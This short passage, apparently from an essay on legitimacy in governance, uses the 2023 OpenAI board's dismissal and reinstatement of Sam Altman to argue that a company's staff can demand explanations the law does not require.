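A company's staff can also demand reasons that the law doesn't require. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI used its legal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying little more than that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. Many of them stood to lose money if a planned share sale fell through, so a fuller explanation might not have changed their minds, but the board had given them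 almost nothing to weigh against that loss.
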